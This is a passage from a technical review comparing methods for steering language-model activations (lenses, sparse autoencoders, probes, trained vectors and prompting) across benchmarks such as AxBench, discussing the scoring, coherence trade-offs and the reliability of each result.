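Belrose and colleagues tested in 2023 whether the directions that matter to the tuned lens also matter to the model. They erased a direction v by setting the activation's dot product with v to its average over the dataset. The influence of v is then the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output before and after the erasure:

influence(v) = mean of KL( output before ‖ output after )

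A search found the direction with the greatest influence on the lens's output, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Erasing the same directions from the model's own activations then showed how much each one influenced the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two rankings of influence agreed closely (Spearman correlation 0.89), and no direction was influential in the lens but not in the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

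In a second experiment, on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens's output changes in the same way as the model's. At each layer, they took the ten most influential directions, replaced the activation's values along them with values from an unrelated text, and compared the resulting shifts in the lens's and the model's probabilities. The shifts agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

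These results are good evidence that the tuned lens reads directions the model uses. They are weaker evidence that those directions can be used to force a word into the output. Erasing a direction, or replacing its values with ones from ordinary text, keeps the activation fairly close to what the model normally produces, but forcing a word may not.

The tuned lens also misses part of how the model responds. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compared it with a lens that keeps the model's later MLPs and replaces only the outputs of the later attention modules with learned constants. On modified versions of both experiments, this lens matched the model better than the tuned lens at every layer. But it isn't linear, so no fixed matrix turns its scores back into an activation, and it would be harder to use for writing to activations.

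### Ten words and 210 prompts

Bhalla and colleagues provide the main evidence that lenses work well for intervention. They compared the tools on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, though they did not have every tool for every model. The edits covered ten topics: beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. For each edit, the model continued a prompt for 30 tokens.

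The 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" or the first words of a sentence about the writer's hopes for the next ten years, so that a model could plausibly mention any of the topics in its answer. If the prompt were a double integral, a good answer would not mention unicorns, so a failed attempt to make the model mention them would reveal little about the tool. Bhalla and colleagues regard the results as a kind of upper bound, since this is about the easiest test of the tools.

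The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that contain the topic's word or phrase. Bhalla and colleagues also recorded the probability the model assigned to the topic's tokens, which they call intervened token probability. This can reveal an edit that makes those tokens more likely, but not by enough to change the sampled text.

Llama 3.1 8B rated the coherence of each output based on its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. To check these ratings, people scored 100 outputs from each model without knowing which method had produced them. The correlation between the human scores and Llama 3.1 8B's ratings ranged from 0.71 for outputs from GPT-2 small to 0.94 for outputs from Llama-3-8B. A rule-based grammar checker also found more errors in outputs with lower ratings (correlations of −0.78 to −0.96), although it can't detect whether a text answers its prompt.

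At any normalised edit distance, the lenses generally had the highest success rate. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to do reasonably well. However, ReFT-r1, the method from Wu and colleagues, did better than the lens on Gemma-2-2B. Its trained directions were available only for layer 20 of that model, so the comparison doesn't cover the other three models.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that the lenses had a much better trade-off between coherence and success than SAEs, probes and steering vectors on every model. Among outputs about as coherent as the model's unedited text, the logit lens succeeded around 50% of the time and the tuned lens around 60%. All the tools did worse than a plain request in the prompt.

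### What the scoring rewards

This measure of success favours the lenses because their edits raise the score of the word that counts as a success. A steering vector that made the model describe espresso and lattes would fail on "coffee" unless the word itself appeared within 30 tokens. Intervened token probability has the same bias.

The problem is easy to see in the outputs from excessively strong edits. Every tool eventually made the models repeat themselves, but only the lenses made them repeat words related to the topic. One lens output was mostly the word "yoga" repeated, which counts as a success, while an overly strong steering vector produced a run of "initially".

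A much cruder method, the logit bias, could also pass this test. It adds a constant to one token's score at the output, without changing the activations. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how much editing activations differs from adding such a bias. Their models had to choose one of 15 software tools, such as a weather or news service, and write its name. To switch a model from one tool to another, they added the difference between the average activations on requests for the two tools. They compared this steering vector with an output direction built from the unembedding vectors for the tools' names.

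At the last layer, writing the first token of the target's name switched more choices than the steering vector did. Near the last layer, the output direction did at least as well as the steering vector. But in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vector switched more choices than an output direction of the same length.

A vocabulary direction may have little more effect than a logit bias when it is applied near the output, and it may not be the best choice in the middle of the network. Bhalla and colleagues edited Gemma-2-2B at layer 20 of 26, which is late enough that their edits may have acted much like a logit bias. They also tried other layers, but their main comparison uses one layer per model.

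This result seems to conflict with *MicroLens*, where the logit lens direction worked at layers 7 to 9. The strength of the push could explain some of the difference, since Wu, Wang and colleagues gave both directions the same length and a longer push along the output direction might have worked. The tasks also differed, and no experiment has yet separated the two explanations.

A clear vocabulary label does not guarantee a useful edit. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) examined steering vectors trained to adapt a model to a task. Vectors from layers near the output pointed to a small set of tokens much more clearly than vectors from earlier layers, but they did not steer better.

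A defender of lenses can argue that the word test is a fair test of labels. If increasing a feature labelled "coffee" doesn't make the model mention coffee, anyone relying on that label should know. Coherence ratings also don't depend on whether the word appears, so a tool that merely forced the word into unsuitable places should lose points there. This defence is reasonable for concrete words, but it doesn't show whether the lens changed what the text was about or only which words it used.

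### How a fragile edit can have the best trade-off

Lens edits lose coherence quickly as they grow. In one of Bhalla and colleagues' examples from Gemma-2-2B, a logit lens edit at a distance of 0.6 produced a readable passage about yoga retreats in Costa Rica, which scored 7 for coherence. At 0.7, an edit on another prompt produced the string of repeated "yoga", which scored 3. Two steering vector examples, at distances of 0.6 and 1.3, both scored 5.

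This can be true even though lenses have the better trade-off between coherence and success, because that trade-off doesn't involve distance. Suppose a lens lowers coherence by 5 points per unit of distance and reaches 50% success at a distance of 0.2. A steering vector lowers coherence by only 2 points per unit but needs a distance of 0.9 to reach 50%. At 50% success, the lens has lowered coherence by 1 point and the steering vector by 1.8.

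One plausible reason is that most of a lens edit lies along directions that strongly affect the output, so a small edit is enough to produce the word and to ruin the text. Much of a steering vector may change things that the later layers don't use, which would make the edit larger with little benefit or harm.

Reconstruction error makes the lens look more fragile than it is. If the low-rank pseudo-inverse drops directions in the standard way, the reconstruction error lies entirely in those directions and the deliberate change entirely in the ones it keeps. The two are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared edit distance. Using the average reconstruction error for Gemma-2-2B, 0.52, the deliberate changes in the two yoga examples come to

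√(0.6² − 0.52²) ≈ 0.30 and √(0.7² − 0.52²) ≈ 0.47

The total distance rose by a sixth, but the deliberate part of the edit probably rose by more than half.

Single examples are a poor guide to the exact slope, and averages over many prompts are more trustworthy. The steering vector output that ended in repetitions of "initially" got the same coherence score as a readable paragraph about practising yoga, which looks like a mistake by the rating model.

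### Perfect probes that steered poorly

The probes had perfect accuracy but needed large edits to produce their topics, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to spurious correlations in the training data. They wrote some of the example pairs by hand and generated the rest with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT tended to write its sentences about coffee in a particular style, a probe could learn that style instead of the topic and still score perfectly on test sentences from the same source.

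The choice of classifier probably isn't the main problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions found by logistic regression with those found by taking the difference in means. For compassion, their cosine similarity was 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty on the Qwen model, where the two groups overlapped more, it was 0.80. Bhalla and colleagues' groups were perfectly separable, and their probe and steering vector edits pointed in similar directions, so whatever went wrong seems to have affected both tools.

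A probe can also reach 100% accuracy when two conditions that help steering are only weakly met. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering worked better when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were further apart.

Another possibility is that the probes found directions that represent which concepts have already been mentioned. Their labels describe sentences the model has read, but the test measures which words it writes next. A direction could encode that coffee has come up without making the model more likely to mention it again.

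*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a more extreme example of a probe that failed to steer. The probe's direction separated errors in a model's written reasoning that carried through from those that did not. Adding that direction at layer 21, at strengths from −10 to 10, changed the error rate no more than adding a random direction did. The vector had length 1, so even the strongest edit may have been small relative to the activation. The result could therefore mean either that the edit was too weak or that the model does not use the direction.

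The scoring rule may also have lowered the probes' scores. A probe trained on whole sentences about yoga could learn a direction for the subject in general, and an output about stretching and breathing that never names yoga would count as a failure. Bhalla and colleagues' results don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

### Edits that point in different directions

Since all the tools add something to an activation, Bhalla and colleagues could compare the directions of their edits. For GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, they computed the cosine similarity between the changes x̂′ − x that different tools made for the same topic. The logit lens and tuned lens edits were very similar, as were the probe and steering vector edits. SAE edits were somewhat similar to those of probes and steering vectors, but their similarity to the lens edits was close to zero.

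Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. If the lens and SAE vectors for "coffee" have a similarity near zero, they are hardly more alike than two random directions.

The measurement understates the similarity somewhat, because x̂′ − x includes the reconstruction error. In the yoga example with a distance of 0.6, the deliberate edit had a length of only about 0.3, so the error would roughly halve the lens's similarity to any vector unrelated to that error. Correcting for this would roughly double the similarity but leave it near zero, so the correction alone wouldn't change the finding for Gemma. The GPT-2 small SAE is a harder case, because its reconstruction error is longer than the activation itself and the measured direction of its edits may mostly reflect that error.

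Wu, Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that an edit can succeed without using the vocabulary direction. They removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the output direction, then rescaled the rest to the vector's original length. Most of the switches between tools still occurred at the middle layers where steering had its largest advantage. When they removed the parts along all 15 tools' output directions, 92 to 100% of the switches still occurred at those layers, but at most 2 of 210 tool pairs switched at the last layer.

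The argument for lenses is limited because a vocabulary direction is only one way to produce a word. Later layers can produce the same word from an activation with no unusual component along that direction.

### Concepts without a token

Bhalla and colleagues also tested three more complex concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B: religious references, gendered language and French. For religion and gender, they raised ten tokens at once, such as "she", "her" and "herself", and scored the outputs with keyword detectors. Scoring by keyword again favours a tool that works by raising particular words.

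No tool performed consistently across the concepts and models. The logit lens was generally best at fitting the concept into a plausible answer. In one output, a writer who enjoyed photographing nature praised God's creation and claimed to be a fan of Jesus. Most of the other tools tended to produce repetition, irrelevant remarks or nonsense, such as claiming that a piano is a "Christian Muslim".

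The vocabulary approach did not work at all for French, because French text needs a different token at each step, and the right one depends on the sentence so far. Raising the scores of a few common words such as "le" and "est" would favour them everywhere, including where they made no sense. Bhalla and colleagues scored the other tools' French outputs with a language detector. Even ReFT-r1 had no direction for French as a whole, so they substituted one labelled "French connective and referential pronouns".

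## The case for directions learned from labelled examples

A vocabulary lens can edit only concepts that a token names, and an SAE can edit only those that became features during training. Labelled examples remove both limits. Someone who can describe a concept (a topic such as apple trees, or a rule such as always giving a telephone number) can have a language model write a few dozen texts that fit the description and a few dozen that don't, then compute a direction from them. Advocates of this approach claim that such a direction steers better than one from an unsupervised dictionary, and better still if it is trained for its effect on the model's output rather than to separate the two groups of texts.

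AxBench, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues, is the main evidence for both claims, but it supports the claim about training much more strongly than the claim about dictionaries.

### 500 concepts and three scores

AxBench tests edits at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each of these layers has its own list of 500 concepts, sampled from the labels of its SAE features on Neuronpedia. Each concept has 144 training texts.

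Wu and colleagues test each edit at several strengths. At each strength, the model answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public set of requests for testing chat models. They pick the strength that does best on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five, so the strength isn't tuned on the instructions used for the reported score. Five answers are weak evidence about any single concept, but 500 concepts give 2,500 test answers per site.

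GPT-4o-mini grades every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three questions. Does the answer contain the concept? Is it related to the instruction? Is it fluent? The harmonic mean combines the three grades:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any grade is zero, the overall score is zero. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe while an edit pushes the model toward coffee, and the model writes a fluent paragraph about coffee that never mentions food. Its grades are 2, 0 and 2. The ordinary mean would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. A pasta recipe that never mentions coffee also gets 0. A recipe that only hints at coffee gets grades of 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5.

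Because the grades are whole numbers, an answer's overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A method that averages 0.2 must have scored zero on at least four in five answers, since every nonzero score is at least 1.

### Good detectors that steer badly

Wu and colleagues report these steering scores:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
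| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

For prompting, another language model turns the concept into an instruction, which goes before the user's request. LoReFT trains a more flexible edit, with four directions instead of one, at four layers. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the model's weights, scored 0.641 for the 2B model and 0.602 for the 9B model on their layer 20 concepts. The supervised steering vector, a single vector trained to make the model predict the concept texts, scored lowest, with 0.072 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.024 at layer 20 of the 9B model.

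Difference in means beat the SAE at every site, but neither did well. Averaged over the four sites, at least 76% of answers scored zero with difference in means, and at least 83% with the SAE. The lead disappears when researchers choose SAE features more carefully. On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also ranks steering methods, a filtered set of SAE features scores 0.546 and 0.470 at the two 9B sites, well above difference in means. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. So a small labelled dataset alone is not enough to beat an SAE.

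The detection test asks how well each method tells texts with the concept from texts without it. The score is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Stanford NLP lists these results:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
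| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompting | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| SAE | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |

Probes and difference in means detect concepts about equally well, with average scores of 0.940 and 0.942, but difference in means steers better, averaging 0.239 to the probe's 0.098. At layer 31 of the 9B model, the probe detects concepts better than difference in means but steers worse. The supervised steering vector also detects concepts well but barely steers. Among these methods, a high detection score is therefore a poor reason to choose a direction for steering.

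The detection test seems fairly easy, since the bag-of-words baseline averages 0.914 using only which words a text contains. A direction could also score well by tracking vocabulary, without matching anything the model uses to write about the concept.

### Training one direction to detect and to steer

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, and it was the best single direction in their comparison. It learns one vector w that has to work as both a detector and an edit. Each training step goes as follows:

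1. Read the concept at every token i of a training text: aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w).
2. Average the k largest readings to get a strength m.
3. Add m · w to the activation at every token.
4. Compute the loss, which is −Σ log p(next token) under the edited model, plus λ times the sum of the readings outside the top k.

Suppose a short text gives readings of 0, 6, 2, 0 and 1, and k is 2. The strength is then (6 + 2)/2 = 4, every activation moves by 4w, and the penalty is λ · 1.

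The training data include texts with the concept and texts without it. On a text about coffee, pushing the model toward coffee lowers the prediction loss, so training favours a w that both detects coffee strongly and produces it. On a text about something else, the same push raises the loss, so training favours a w whose reading is close to zero, which switches the edit off. The penalty keeps the detector from responding weakly to everything.

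Joint training should help because it keeps ReFT-r1 from relying on a quirk of style alone, which a probe can do. Adding a direction for that quirk to the activations would do little to help the model predict texts about coffee, so the loss would stay high.

During training, the strength α comes from a finished text that already contains the concept. That text doesn't exist yet when someone steers the model, so they choose α themselves and add αw.

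At layer 20 of the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 against 0.024 for the supervised steering vector, which learns from the same kind of prediction loss without the detector. Later experiments suggest that joint training doesn't explain this gap. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a constant vector to predict the concept texts, with no detector. It scored 0.504 and 0.633 at layer 20 of the 2B and 9B models, almost the same as ReFT-r1's 0.509 and 0.630. The detector seems to have made ReFT-r1 good at detecting concepts without making it better at steering.

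### What went wrong with the supervised steering vector

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, raised the supervised steering vector's scores with a small change to training. At each step, they added the vector at a strength drawn at random from a fixed set, instead of always using strength 1. The vector then scored 0.663 and 0.568 on the 2B model and 0.788 and 0.580 on the 9B model, higher than ReFT-r1 at all four sites.

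Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, also attribute the original failure to the fixed strength, so they train the strength α alongside the direction v. But the two interact. If both are updated quickly, the edit αv grows out of control, and if one is updated much faster than the other, the slower one contributes almost nothing.

To find a balance, they work out how each quantity should scale with n, the number of coordinates in an activation, when training with the Adam optimiser. They assume that Adam rescales gradients so that their size doesn't depend on n. The product of the two learning rates must stay roughly constant as n grows, so that the edit changes by a useful amount at every step without growing out of control. They therefore make the direction's learning rate proportional to 1/√n and the strength's proportional to √n. They start the strength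 at β√n, where β is a number they tune, and get the best results with β above 1. For Gemma-2-2B, n is 2,304 and √n is 48, so the strength should start at several dozen or more instead of 1.

Training the strength in this way raised the score from 0.663 to 0.736 at layer 10 of the 2B model, and from 0.788 to 0.821 at layer 20 of the 9B model. It also replaced the search for a good strength for each new concept with a single round of tuning per layer.

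The fixed strength is probably not the whole explanation, because Heyman and Vandeputte did not draw random strengths and their constant vector still worked. Bao and colleagues found that trained vectors are highly sensitive to learning rates and starting values, so the original supervised vector may have been badly tuned. Either way, its score of 0.024 is no longer good evidence against training a vector for its effect on the output.

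### Better training targets

A vector trained to predict concept texts learns only to imitate. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this is a poor match for chat models, whose developers have tuned them on preferences between answers. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses pairs of answers to the same instruction x: y_c, which contains the concept, and y, which doesn't. With the edit in place, training increases

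Δ⁺ = (β/|y_c|) · log p(y_c | x) − (1/|y|) · log p(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Dividing by length stops longer answers from losing just because they have more tokens. The weight β (a different quantity from the β in the starting strength) is the gap between the unedited model's log probabilities for y and y_c, or 1 if the gap is smaller than that. Answers that the model would hardly ever give therefore count for more.

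A second term, Δ⁻, measures how strongly the model favours y after the part of the activation that points along the vector is deleted. The full loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the sigmoid function. Minimising it increases both terms, which trains the same vector to add a concept and to suppress it.

An earlier preference method, BiPO, scored only 0.173 to 0.217 across the four sites. It measures improvement relative to the unedited model, which discourages large departures from that model's normal behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this explains the low scores, because steering here is meant to cause large departures, such as bringing the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer to a programming question. RePS drops the comparison with the unedited model, and its vectors scored 0.756 and 0.606 on the 2B model and 0.892 and 0.624 on the 9B model.

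They also tested two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, on 100 concepts. RePS vectors scored 1.230 and 1.269, vectors trained to predict text scored 1.219 and 1.228, and prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547. These scores can't be compared with those for the smaller models because the answers were longer and the dataset was different. Within each model, however, vectors did best among the trained edits, though they were the simplest. On the 27B model, LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS scored 0.982 and 0.436. The settings for LoRA and LoReFT may have needed more tuning, but extra flexibility doesn't guarantee better steering.

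Heyman and Vandeputte take prompting itself as the training target. They run a model on an answer with and without a steering prompt and subtract the activations, which shows what the prompt does to each token. The prompt changes some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes all of them equally. Their method therefore computes a separate strength for each token:

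strength = max(0, h · w + b)

It multiplies a learned direction by this strength, and training brings the edited activations close to those of the prompted model. Applied at every layer, the method scored 0.871 and 1.120 on the layer 20 concepts, higher than prompting on both models. The scores improved because the answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model they also became noticeably less relevant to their instructions.

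The need for labelled examples of each new concept may also be temporary. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a written description of the concept and the user's prompt. The labelled data go into training that network, which can then produce vectors for concepts it has never seen. Its scores here are for concepts that were in its training data:

| Method | Training target | 2B, layer 20 concepts | 9B, layer 20 concepts |
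|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | None | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | Predict the texts and detect the concept | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector with random strengths | Predict texts with the concept | 0.568 | 0.788 |
| RePS vector | Prefer answers with the concept | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| *HyperSteer* | Produce a vector from a description | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Token-specific edits at all layers | Match a prompted model's activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |
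| Prompting | None | 0.731 | 1.075 |

All the trained methods beat difference in means by a wide margin. Several research groups found this using different training targets, and it is the best evidence for training a direction for its effect on the model.

### Damage that the score leaves out

AxBench measures relevance and fluency, but not whether the model can still do other tasks. Bao and colleagues tested steered models on a short version of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Vectors trained to predict concept texts, added at every token, cut accuracy from 79% to 10.7% on Gemma-2-2B, from 93% to 8.6% on Gemma-2-9B, and from 97% to 6.6% on Qwen2.5-32B. With steering prompts for the same concepts, accuracy was 61%, 88.6% and 93.4%.

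Much of this damage comes from editing the model while it writes. Bao and colleagues therefore also trained vectors that edit only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, though these edits can still affect how the model processes later tokens. With these vectors, accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell only to 50.5%, 68.4% and 78.2%.

These small edits also steered better. With a preference objective, they beat prompting on Gemma-2-2B (0.803 at layer 10, against 0.698) and Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 against 1.060, tested on 100 concepts), but not on Gemma-2-9B (0.905 at layer 20, against 1.075). On long prompts, however, the four-token edits steered the two Gemma models less well than edits at every token did.

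### How far to trust the benchmark

The most obvious complaint is that the concepts come from automatically generated SAE labels. If a label is wrong, the other methods train on texts that match the label, while the SAE has to use a feature that represents something else. But taking concepts from these labels also helps the SAE, because it guarantees that every concept has a feature. In one model, Bhalla and colleagues could not find features even for topics as ordinary as yoga.

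One variant in AxBench ignores the SAE features' labels and picks the feature that best separates the labelled texts. This raised average detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering stayed about the same, going from 0.165 to 0.157. Bad feature labels may therefore explain most of the SAE's poor detection, but choosing features by detection doesn't improve its steering.

Another concern is that GPT-4o-mini both wrote the concept texts and graded the answers. A vector trained on its writing might pick up its style, and the judge might prefer that style. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overlap by having DeepSeek-V3.2 write the training texts, while GPT-4o-mini still grades the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote both texts in each pair, in reply to the same instruction, so the vectors can't pick up a difference between two writers.

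On 50 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, RePS raised the concept grade by 0.919, the supervised steering vector by 0.706, ReFT-r1 by 0.683 and difference in means by 0.314. Prompting raised it by 0.957. The trained directions still did much better than difference in means, so their advantage doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini's style.

The training texts nevertheless closely resemble the test. Both consist of answers that include a concept unrelated to the request, and the instructions for writing the training texts allow some incoherence as long as the concept appears. Unlike difference in means, the trained methods learn to produce such answers, so part of their lead may come from training on this particular task.

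Yang and colleagues switched the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish to test how well the results carried over. Most methods still brought the concept into the answer, but relevance and fluency often fell. ReFT-r1 kept 66% of its overall improvement, RePS 57% and difference in means 46%. The token-specific edits at all layers kept 92%, and prompting lost none of its improvement.

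On the 9B model, difference in means reached a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while ReFT-r1 and the token-specific edits needed more. But the full effect of difference in means is much smaller, so it is better suited to a quick first attempt than to getting the best result.

AxBench tests only two layers of each model, and a method might do better at a layer it leaves out. ReFT-r1, difference in means, the SAE and the probe rank in that order at all four tested layers, which suggests that the ranking does not depend on one layer. The margins are less stable, and ReFT-r1 drops from 0.630 at layer 20 of the 9B model to 0.401 at layer 31. Each layer has its own list of concepts, but harder concepts probably did not cause the drop, because prompting scores almost the same on both lists.

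The judge is about as reliable as a person, but people agree only moderately with each other. According to Yang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues had five people each grade 30 answers from six methods at layer 20 of the 9B model. The judge's grades correlated with the human grades at 0.58, and the people's grades correlated with each other at 0.57. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of the random error but not any consistent bias in the judge's grades. Errors in judging could explain the gap between 1.075 for prompting and 1.120 for its best imitator, but the gap between 0.024 and 0.788 for two versions of the supervised steering vector is far too large for that.

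## The case for sparse autoencoders with well-chosen features

On AxBench, SAEs averaged less than 0.2 on a steering scale that runs to 2. Defenders of SAEs attribute this low score to the choice of features. An SAE's dictionary contains thousands of features, and many of them hardly affect what the model writes. People also tend to label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and that label may not describe the effect of turning the feature up. On this view, SAE features can steer well, but the benchmark mostly tested badly chosen ones.

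### Golden Gate Claude

AxBench's low scores contrasted with a famous demonstration from May 2024. For 24 hours, the public could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model typically recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

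In the research behind the demonstration, Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature at 10 times its maximum activation in the model's middle layer, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for addition at 5 times its maximum made the model misread code. When given a function that multiplies two numbers and the inputs 1 and 2, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns their sum.

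Templeton and colleagues labelled these features using only texts that activated them, but the labels also predicted the effects of edits in texts where the features were inactive. They also built difference-in-means directions from the same few examples that had helped them find each feature. In most cases these directions failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where clamping the feature worked. In AxBench, which used 144 texts per concept, difference-in-means directions outperformed SAE features, so the SAE's advantage may hold only when examples are scarce.

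The demonstration and the benchmark are compatible. Templeton and colleagues chose features that were easy to interpret and did not present them as typical, while AxBench averaged over hundreds of features whose effects nobody had checked.

The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is imprecise. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues also found that the feature activates more weakly on other landmarks and tourist attractions. Since clamping pushes the feature far above its normal range, the name probably describes the effect of the edit better than it describes most of the feature's ordinary activations.

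### Detecting a concept and producing it

An experiment by Templeton and colleagues suggests why labels based on activating texts can mislead. They gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and removed each active feature in turn. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. The California feature ranked 97th by activation but was among the five most important for the answer.

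A feature can also detect one thing and produce another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the example of a feature that is active on words such as "cat" and "kitten" but makes "cute" and "lovely" more likely. They used an AI agent to describe what activates each feature and how it affects the output, for features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The two meanings differed for 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions of both.

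Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure each side with a score. They begin by applying the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction and keeping the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Call this list ℓ. Then they collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the most activating token from each, which gives a set T. The input score is the share of T that also appears in ℓ:

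input score = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ ℓ}| / |T|

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and raise the feature by 10 times the largest feature activation there. They find the token from ℓ that the model now ranks highest, and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P after the edit minus P before it. With a vocabulary of 256,000, even a token ranked 1,000th loses only 0.4% of its probability to the rank term, so the score is close to a plain increase in probability.

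Two features from Gemma-2-2B show the difference. One in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Raising it moderately did nothing useful, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are all forms of "hair". Raising it made the model continue "She saw a" with a fairly coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

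Few features score highly on both measures, and those that do tend to produce words that often follow their top token, rather than the token itself. One such feature, whose top token was "contact", made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

### What filtering by output score adds

Arad and colleagues tested 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Without a filter, 20-token continuations averaged about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random subsets of the same size gave no significant gain. Part of the improvement comes from dropping early layers, since keeping only features from later layers gave an average of about 0.8. The test is also somewhat circular, because the same list of tokens determines both the output score and what counts as success.

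AxBench is a better test, because it scores the text against a separate label for the concept. Arad and colleagues repeated it on Gemma-2-9B with several thresholds:

| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
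| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Much of the reported nearly threefold improvement appeared before any filtering. The unfiltered repeat accounts for 29% of the total gain at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. Filtering alone multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions or because a language model's grades are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a way of averaging that can raise scores but never lower them. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first average each grade over a concept's five test answers, then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another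 gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench scores both at zero. Averaging the grades first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. This order raises scores most when some of a method's answers leave out the concept and others don't follow the instruction.

The filtered SAE's lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 against 0.401) is weak evidence that it steers better, since ReFT-r1's score comes from the original benchmark. The two scores also cover different sets of concepts. AxBench pairs each concept with a single feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the test, whereas ReFT-r1's average covers all 500 concepts. The filter identifies concepts that an SAE can steer toward, but it does not find better features for the concepts it drops.

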